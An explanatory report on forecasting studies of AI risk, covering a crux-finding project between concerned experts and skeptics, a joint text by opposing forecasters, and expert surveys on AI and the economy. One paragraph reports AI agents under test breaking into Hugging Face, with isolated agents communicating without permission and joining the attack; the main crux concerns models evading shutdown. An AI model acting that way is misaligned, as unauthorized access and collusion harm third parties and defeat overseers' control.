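Suppose someone puts the probability of the catastrophe at 25% and has found a crux with a 20% chance of occurring. They would lower their forecast to 6.2% if it occurs and raise it to 29.7% if it does not. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by 20% and 80%, must be 25%, because someone who expected to end up lower on average should lower their forecast now.

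The divergence is about 0.054 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the rise to 29.7%. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. That is about 5% of the 0.244 this person would gain by learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

This is close to what the project achieved. Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's own best question and found a median of 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics.

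The measure gives little weight to dramatic but unlikely events. For example, the skeptics' median forecast would rise from about 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. But the skeptics gave this scenario only a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn very little from the question.

A second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), shows whether an answer would bring two people closer together. If they give the catastrophe probabilities a and b, their disagreement is

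D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

and the value of discrimination is the amount by which they can expect it to shrink:

VOD = D now − [p × D if C happens + (1 − p) × D if it does not]

The organisers calculated the weight p, a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, from the geometric mean of their odds. A negative value means the two will probably disagree more once they learn the answer.

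### The best shared crux

The strongest shared crux was whether evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. The conclusion had to come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, or from a similar group. The concerned group's median forecast was 25% and the skeptics' was 1%. Of the 121 possible pairs of one concerned and one skeptical participant, 49 had some version of this question as their best shared crux.

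The forecasts below are from the pair in the middle of the ranking, a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

| | Now | If an evaluator finds the abilities | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's probability of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's probability of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
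| Disagreement D | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which makes the compromise about 22%. The expected disagreement afterwards is 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466, roughly 5% less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the gap of 22.7 points by this percentage, to about 21.5 points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly reduces it slightly less, to 21.7 points.

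The gap between Yael and Blake is expected to narrow because evaluators probably won't find the abilities, which would make Yael less worried. If an evaluator did find them, the gap would widen to 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move.

It also depends on the two disagreeing about how likely the crux is. By Yael's own probabilities, Yael's forecast should on average stay the same. It falls on average only because the compromise of 22% makes the reassuring answer more likely than Yael thinks. Two people who gave a crux the same probability could not expect it to bring them closer on this measure, however much the answer mattered to either of them. People looking for shared cruxes should therefore look for events that the two sides predict differently.

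Low forecasts also limit how much people can expect to change their minds. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or higher. Most skeptics therefore had to expect small changes, whichever questions the organisers chose.

### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that people had not engaged enough, or had not understood the other side's arguments, as critics of the tournament had suggested.

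In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Each group described its opponents' arguments much as the opponents did. For instance, both groups reported that skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and distrusted arguments without real examples. Both also reported that concerned participants thought it was technically difficult to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a problem known as alignment.

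Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation in one part of their report and strong evidence in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because a person can list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

### Events before 2030

The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should have agreed more once they assumed the same events. The table shows median forecasts for some of the possible cruxes. The last two columns give the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it does not.

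| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Catastrophe, concerned (yes / no) | Catastrophe, skeptics (yes / no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
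| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The groups disagreed about many of these events, but most of the gap between their forecasts remained when both assumed the same outcome. Even if evaluators found the three abilities, the concerned group's median would be 25% and the skeptical group's would be 1%.

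Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people who already thought like them would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably reasoned that if someone they trusted had changed their mind, there must be good new evidence, rather than planning to copy that person. But the median skeptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers changed their minds. One skeptic explained that since these researchers were not convincing now, there was little reason to follow them later.

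That question was also the most likely to widen the disagreement between the groups. The forecast of a concerned participant, alias Riley, would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they did not. The forecast of the skeptic in the middle pair, alias Claire, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Since both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, they could expect to disagree more in 2030 than in 2023.

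Some popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. In both groups, the median participant would not change their estimate of the risk if the US economy grew fast before 2030, or if a law required companies to test AI systems before release. Many participants did not think 4% growth was unusual enough to indicate much about AI.

AI effectively settled the mathematics question in 2026 by solving two of the Millennium Prize Problems. Both groups had thought this unlikely, and the concerned experts had thought it less likely than the skeptics had. By their own forecasts, however, it should barely change their estimates of the risk.

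### The longer run

The groups agreed much more about some long-range questions. The skeptics put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned group put it at 88%. The term referred to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". Skeptics argued that the remaining 5% of domains might include important work that only humans can do, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

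The participants also estimated the chance of a broader set of severe harms from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The two groups' estimates were closer for broader harms and longer periods.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
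| Any of the severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 5 |
| Any of the severe harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise the last row and conclude that the groups differ largely about timing. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger to come before 2100, while the skeptics gave the harms a 12% chance in the 22nd century and 20% in the eight centuries after that. But the definition of harm matters at least as much as the period. Within this century alone, the ratio between the groups' forecasts falls from 167 for existential catastrophe to about 5 for the broader harms. These include a world where people survive but are miserable, which the skeptics found much easier to imagine than a world without people.

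Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over 1,000 years, so agreement at that range is weak evidence that either group is right. The agreement is more useful for policy, since several skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warrants the same response as a 25% chance.

The concerned and skeptical groups' forecasts of economic growth did not overlap. The median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. The highest probability from a skeptic was 11.2%, and the lowest from a concerned participant was 15%. Ten participants thought that such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some argued that growth this fast would mean people had learned to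 control their AI systems, and others that AI capable of producing it would also be capable of great harm. Agreeing on a growth forecast would therefore not settle the disagreement about risk.

### Disagreements that go beyond AI

The last explanation was that the groups reason differently about the future in general. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories rarely match what happens. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and often pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

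Both groups agreed that long chains of specific events are unlikely, but they applied this to opposite outcomes. Skeptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Five such events, each with an independent 50% chance, give a 3% probability of extinction. Concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Five such conditions, each with an independent 90% chance, give a 41% probability of extinction. The two results differ by more than a factor of ten, even though none of the individual probabilities looks extreme.

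This explanation fits the transcripts and the survey answers, but it has the weakest support of the four. Rosenberg and colleagues based it on what they noticed during the project and did not measure participants' general outlook. They suggest testing whether the same people disagree about theoretical arguments in debates unrelated to AI.

If the explanation is right, it also limits what lists of cruxes can achieve. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* uses this project as an example of comparing people's views through many conditional questions, and notes that people who disagree often think about the world in different terms. Two people can answer the same 37 questions even if none of the questions lets either of them express the main reason for their view.

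### How far to trust the results

With 11 people in each group, a few individuals could change the ranking of the cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by drawing many random samples from their participants. The concerned group's top cruxes stayed near the top, but much of the skeptics' ranking was noise.

Some answers also changed with the time people spent on them. In the ten-minute version of the question about two escalating disasters, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe rose to 37% if the disasters happened. In the one-hour version it fell to 17%, perhaps because people had thought about how governments would react. There is also little evidence that anyone is good at conditional forecasts like these. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, but some lowered them because of policy news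 during the project.

The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, which suits a study of why people disagree. But the gap of about 20 percentage points does not measure how far apart experts are in general, because people with forecasts between 1% and 10% were mostly missing. The funder's staff also helped to choose the concerned group, whose members may share assumptions that other AI researchers do not. Researchers at a university or an AI company might have proposed different cruxes.

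The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Skeptics also had extra reading about the risks and question sessions with outside experts who took those risks seriously. The project was therefore a fairly good test of whether more exposure to the case for concern would change skeptics' minds, and most skeptics hardly changed theirs. It was a weaker test of whether more exposure to the skeptics' case would change the minds of concerned participants.

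### What has happened since

Evaluators have reported findings that bear on the main crux. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, while being tested, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated with each other without permission, and about 700 joined the attack. Two months later, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited.

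The first report makes a positive answer more plausible than it was in 2023, especially on evading control. But neither an investigation of one incident nor a review of a company's claims tests all three abilities, and the question stays open until the end of 2030.

Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers on the list, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. This suggests that he has not halved his estimate. The other four could still halve theirs, but if fewer than three of the five do, the concerned group's forecasts imply that it will become more worried and the gap will widen.

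### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

A second attempt at collaboration between opponents began with two publications from April 2025. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

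The two sides expected to find little common ground. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle position between them is hard to find, and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. But at a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then drafted a joint text, which the others rewrote until everyone accepted it. The magazine Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

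Much of the text depends on a definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply, including learning and adapting to new situations. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that its arrival within the next decade would not be normal at all. They expected AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also thought such systems might still fail to book a flight in 2029, and that strong AGI would probably not arrive before then.

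On policy, they agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be open about their safety measures and allow independent audits. They also agreed that governments need more technical expertise and should watch for secret attempts to develop much more capable AI.

Their remaining disputes are mostly about the links between the separate parts of the forecast:

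- **Benchmarks.** Kapoor and Narayanan think that high scores reveal little about whether AI can do a job, and expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The other side accepts that there is a gap but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of AI research skills as important evidence.
- **Speed.** Kapoor and Narayanan think that strong AGI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit its pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research.
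- **Safety.** Kapoor and Narayanan would rely heavily on ways of controlling AI that work even if it has the wrong goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect these controls to fail against superhuman AI, which makes alignment essential.

The text contains few probabilities, so someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of failing to book flights in 2029 and someone who thinks the chance is 80% could both sign it. The policy agreements are more valuable because they do not depend on who is right about the timing.

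Some of the shared forecasts can already be checked, and the one about benchmarks is holding up so far. Kapoor and colleagues had said that AI might master even ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that had not yet been released, by 2027 or 2028. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to a statement by the test's makers that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

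But both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own in early 2029. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that in October 2026 one of its models found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The forecast failed less than a year after its publication, even though people with very different views had agreed on it.

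The "AI 2027" side has changed its dates twice. In April 2025, the median years Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint text, they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", then moved to much earlier dates. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

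Kapoor and Narayanan gave no median year for strong AGI, so nobody can track their forecasts in the same way. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls an interview in which Narayanan named one possible crux, a fairly general personal assistant that works without special setup in 2025 or 2026. The AI Futures Project's main evidence for its new dates is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Someone who thinks the real obstacles lie outside the laboratory could accept that estimate and still expect slow change in the wider economy. Both sides said in the joint text that they were working on measures to tell early which of their two predicted futures is happening. These would need to cover adoption as well as research.

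### AI as an assistant to the opponents

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* describes how Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to help organise a dispute between psychologists. The dispute was about people's tendency to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and whether this tendency is stronger when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. Mellers had arbitrated between Kahneman and Hertwig 25 years earlier.

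The models extracted each side's claims from the published debate, helped identify the central disagreements and proposed experiments. The researchers refined these proposals and ran two experiments, varying the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities. People overestimated the minority's share, and overestimated it more when that group was also a minority where they lived. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

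An AI model could do similar work in a dispute about AI risk, for example by turning 250 rough ideas into precise questions. But the psychologists were able to test their disagreement directly, which people arguing about the year 2100 cannot do. Mellers and colleagues also did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the experiments may have brought the camps together without much help from the AI.

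## Economists, AI developers and forecasters answer the same questions, 2025 to 2026

The concerned and skeptical participants' growth forecasts did not overlap, but there were only 22 participants, and the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed. A survey of people recruited by profession gives a better idea of how much the fields disagree, as long as everyone answers the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute and outside researchers have run two such surveys. In one, four groups answered questions about the American economy up to 2050. In the other, the same panel of experts responds roughly once a month.

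### Three versions of the year 2030

Karger and colleagues collected forecasts for the economic survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and got usable answers from 121, or 2.5%. The economists who answered were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Weighting their answers by experience and continent made little difference to the results. But this weighting can't correct for any difference in opinion between people willing to spend a working day on a survey about AI and those who aren't.

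All respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can handle almost all those that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. With rapid progress, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, does years of research in months or days and writes prize-quality novels, while robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. The descriptions don't specify how widely people use these systems.

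Participants gave each scenario a probability. They then forecast growth, employment and other outcomes overall and under each of the three scenarios. The researchers checked each participant's answers for consistency and let participants correct any that conflicted. For example, an overall growth forecast of 5% is inconsistent with forecasts of 2%, 3% and 4% in the three scenarios.

If two people's growth forecasts still differ when both assume rapid progress, they disagree about the economy and not only about AI.

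### What the groups expected

On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% probability. The table shows each group's median forecasts. Growth is the annual average for 2045–2049, and the last two columns are for 2050. For comparison, 62% of American adults were working or looking for work in early 2026, and the richest tenth of households held 71% of the wealth in 2023.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, if rapid | Adults in the labour force, if rapid | Wealth of the richest tenth, if rapid |
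|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

The groups agreed much more closely on employment than on growth. Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one to estimate that AI would account for roughly 10 million of the missing workers in the economists' forecast. An ageing population and other trends would account for the rest.

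In the economists' rapid scenario, the economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. That is a big change, but it has a precedent, since American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. No group's median was close to the 30% growth that some publications discuss. The economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario, with median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of 1% and 7% for growth in the late 2040s.

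The economists and the public made similar forecasts but disagreed on policy. The public was more likely to support a federal job guarantee (57.1%, compared with 13.7% of the economists) and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month (47.9%, compared with 37.4%). The economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 71.8% supported. They expected the job guarantee to do more than any other proposal to keep people in the labour force, so most of them must have opposed it for other reasons.

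### Dividing up the variation in the forecasts

The pooled growth forecasts of a group vary partly because each person is uncertain and partly because people disagree. Both can concern either the pace of AI progress or what that progress does to the economy. Karger and colleagues separate the four parts with a rule called the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R)] + Var(E[Y | R])

Here Y is growth, R is whether AI progress is rapid, and E is an average weighted by probability. E[Var(Y | R)] is the variation that would remain if people knew the scenario. Var(E[Y | R]) is the variation that comes from not knowing it. The researchers then split each term into uncertainty within each forecaster's answers and disagreement between forecasters.

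They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters, whose standard deviations are in brackets.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% (0.9) | 2.0% (0.6) |
| B | 10% | 6.0% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

Together, A and B give rapid progress a 25% chance. A contributes four fifths of that probability, so their pooled growth forecast for the rapid scenario is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. Their pooled forecast for the other scenario is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%, which is 5.36 percentage points lower.

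The variance between the scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36², or 5.39. Disagreement about AI progress accounts for 0.65 of this, because A's and B's probabilities are each 15 percentage points from their average of 25%, and 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65. The remaining 4.74 comes from their own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

Within the scenarios, A's and B's own uncertainty about growth adds 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47. Their disagreement about growth adds only 0.19, because they differ by two points in the less likely scenario but by only 0.4 points in the more likely one.

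The total is 6.05. The next table shows how it divides into percentages, along with the results for real forecasts of growth in 2025–2029.

| | Uncertainty about growth | Disagreement about growth | Uncertainty about AI progress | Disagreement about AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8% | 3% | 78% | 11% |
| Economists | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| AI experts | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
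| Superforecasters | 83.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| General public | 75.5% | 17.5% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists differ mainly over what capable AI would do to the economy. The economists' disagreement about growth within a scenario is about 50 times as large as their disagreement about growth that comes from differing views on AI progress.

The 0.3% is small even though the economists disagreed about AI progress. The shares imply that rapid progress raises their pooled growth forecast by only about one percentage point, and that a typical economist's probability of rapid progress is about eight points from the average. That difference in probability changes the growth forecast by only about 0.08 points (8% of one point), while economists who assume the same scenario typically differ from their average forecast by about 0.6 points.

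The pattern also holds for the other groups, and for the economists and AI experts combined. It is stronger in some of the forecasts for 2050. For example, disagreement within the scenarios accounts for 61.7% of the variance in the AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation that year, more than their own uncertainty does.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite, in a line that Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham argued that people largely agree on how fast firms adopt new technology and how well it can replace human services, but disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive.

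In February 2026 the institute's monthly panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study. Yet the median overall growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5% in both samples, which suggests that economists' beliefs about AI did not determine their growth forecasts.

The panel also included computer scientists, whose median probability of rapid progress was 15%, slightly lower than the economists'. But given the same scenario of rapid progress, they expected growth of 5.0%, compared with the economists' 3.0%. This is fairly strong evidence against Cunningham's view as an explanation of how these two fields differ.

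The 0.3% may also be too low. Each scenario combines progress in software with progress in robotics, so two people who assume "rapid" progress may picture different machines. The decomposition would then count part of their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small. Judging by the written explanations, most people who departed from the scenario descriptions did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

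A more definite problem is that the analysis merges the slow and moderate scenarios. The researchers had asked for 10th and 90th percentile forecasts only overall and under rapid progress, so they had to derive a single distribution for the other two scenarios combined. The economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was. A quarter of them gave it about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. If two economists both give rapid progress 14%, but one gives slow progress 17% and the other 60%, their overall growth forecasts will differ by about a quarter of a percentage point even if both use the group's median growth forecast for each scenario. That difference comes entirely from their views on AI progress, but the decomposition counts it as economic disagreement. A rough correction would raise the share for disagreement about AI progress from 0.3% to perhaps 2%, still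 far below the share for disagreement about growth.

The scenarios also stop at 2030. People who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different progress from the following 20 years of research, and the decomposition counts this as disagreement about economic effects too. The 2050 results are therefore much weaker evidence than the 2030 results.

The researchers capped growth at 10% a year to keep a few extreme answers from dominating. For the late 2040s, a quarter of the AI experts had a median forecast of 10% or more under rapid progress. The researchers also dropped people whose answers implied a negative variance for the merged scenario. For growth in 2030, this excluded 22% of the AI experts and 38% of the public.

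The survey itself may also have pulled the growth forecasts together. The forecast entry screen prominently displayed past data, and Karger and colleagues say that participants may have stayed too close to it. In the 2022 tournament, a list of rare events had changed the public's estimates of extinction enormously. Historical growth rates are a sensible starting point, so their effect was probably much smaller. But if they held down the forecasts for rapid progress, they also reduced the gap between the scenarios, and therefore the measured importance of disagreement about AI.

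The size of that gap explains much of the dispute. If someone expects rapid AI progress to produce growth of 30% a year, each ten percentage points they add to the probability of rapid progress raises their expected growth by almost three points. Among people who expect such high growth, disagreement about AI progress could easily matter most. Some people in the AI industry hold such views, but few took part in the survey. Karger and colleagues are probably right about the economists and AI experts they surveyed, at least for 2030, but their data can't settle why the most extreme public forecasts differ.

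### A panel that answers every month

LEAP, the panel that supplied the February comparison, began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Its 339 experts each earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for people whom policymakers might consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. The second survey, reported in the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

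A typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about eight hours for the economic study. Monthly surveys can cover more topics and show when people change their minds, but leave less time to think about each answer.

The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts on most questions, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the differences were rarely statistically significant. Experts differed more from the public. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Superforecasters usually expected slightly slower progress than the experts, with one exception. They expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25% and the public 15%.

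Individual experts differed much more from each other than the groups did. A quarter of them forecast that AI would assist with 9% of working hours or less, and another quarter forecast 30% or more. Across all questions that let experts give a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation and their own uncertainty for 49%. In the economists' forecasts of growth by 2030, disagreement accounted for only about 16%, probably because economists can start from decades of growth figures, while someone forecasting the use of generative AI has only a few years of data.

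### How the forecasts had changed by mid-2026

Nine months later, the panel's organisers repeated one of their first questions, which asks how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale proposed by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is an event like the rise of humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) compared the answers of people who took part both times.

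| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without a debate between them, presumably because both were watching the same developments. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups argued for months and stayed far apart, although they were arguing about a much more extreme outcome. The public's answers hardly changed, so their distance from the experts' answers increased from 0.68 to 0.81.

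About three quarters of respondents stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The averages don't show that many people became less impressed with AI during the same nine months.

The superforecasters also no longer expected slower progress on every measure. One question used a test by the evaluator METR that measures the length of programming tasks AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the median member of the public.

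Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every occupation, for no more than five times the cost.

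### When a number loses its explanation

LEAP also asks for written reasons, and a disagreement about one summary shows why they matter. The fifth survey asked about ForecastBench, the institute's test comparing AI programs with superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the public. A blog post by the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group.

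Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of the superforecasters who gave an early date also argued that the result would mean little. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and AI programs now answer different questions, so comparing the two requires a statistical adjustment. Many questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps. The institute also tests several programs every two weeks, so one could pass the threshold by luck.

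The full survey report mentioned the disagreement over what the milestone would mean, but the blog post said only that its significance was "debated". Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question, and AI programs have since caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Its complaint about the summary is still fair, because someone who expects AI to pass a test early may think that AI is very capable or just that the test is weak.

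There was also a problem with the panel's forecast of overall AI progress. Panel members estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in 2030, and their average answer for "rapid" was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* criticised the framing, and the institute revised both texts.

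### Which forecasts can already be scored

The clearest early result is about programming. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. However, the hard section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter notes that the earlier leading models had already solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the scores suggest.

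AI nearly reached another forecast level while people were still answering the survey. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour programming tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Less than three weeks after it opened, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both cases fit the finding from the 2022 tournament that experts and superforecasters tend to underestimate AI on benchmarks.

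The question about the Millennium Prize Problems is harder to score. The panel had to judge whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. Six of the seven were unsolved when the panel answered in 2025. The mathematician Levent Alpöge has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, as Williams reported in November 2026, but a proof alone is not enough for a "yes". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, has to report credibly that a solution exists. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important and probably could not have been produced without AI.

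If the Clay Institute reports a solution by the end of 2027 and the other condition is met, the median expert's 10% forecast for that date will get a penalty of 1.62 on Brier's original scale. If the institute reports nothing by then, the answer counts as "no" and the penalty will be 0.02, even though the mathematical work will be the same.

The experts' reasons show that some forecasts depended more on the Clay Institute's rules than on AI's abilities. Many experts with low forecasts mentioned that the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made a positive result by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. But the question requires only a report that a solution exists, not a prize. Others argued that AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts these problems seemed to need. How much Alpöge's proof counts against that argument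 depends on which of its ideas came from Claude. Experts with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems.

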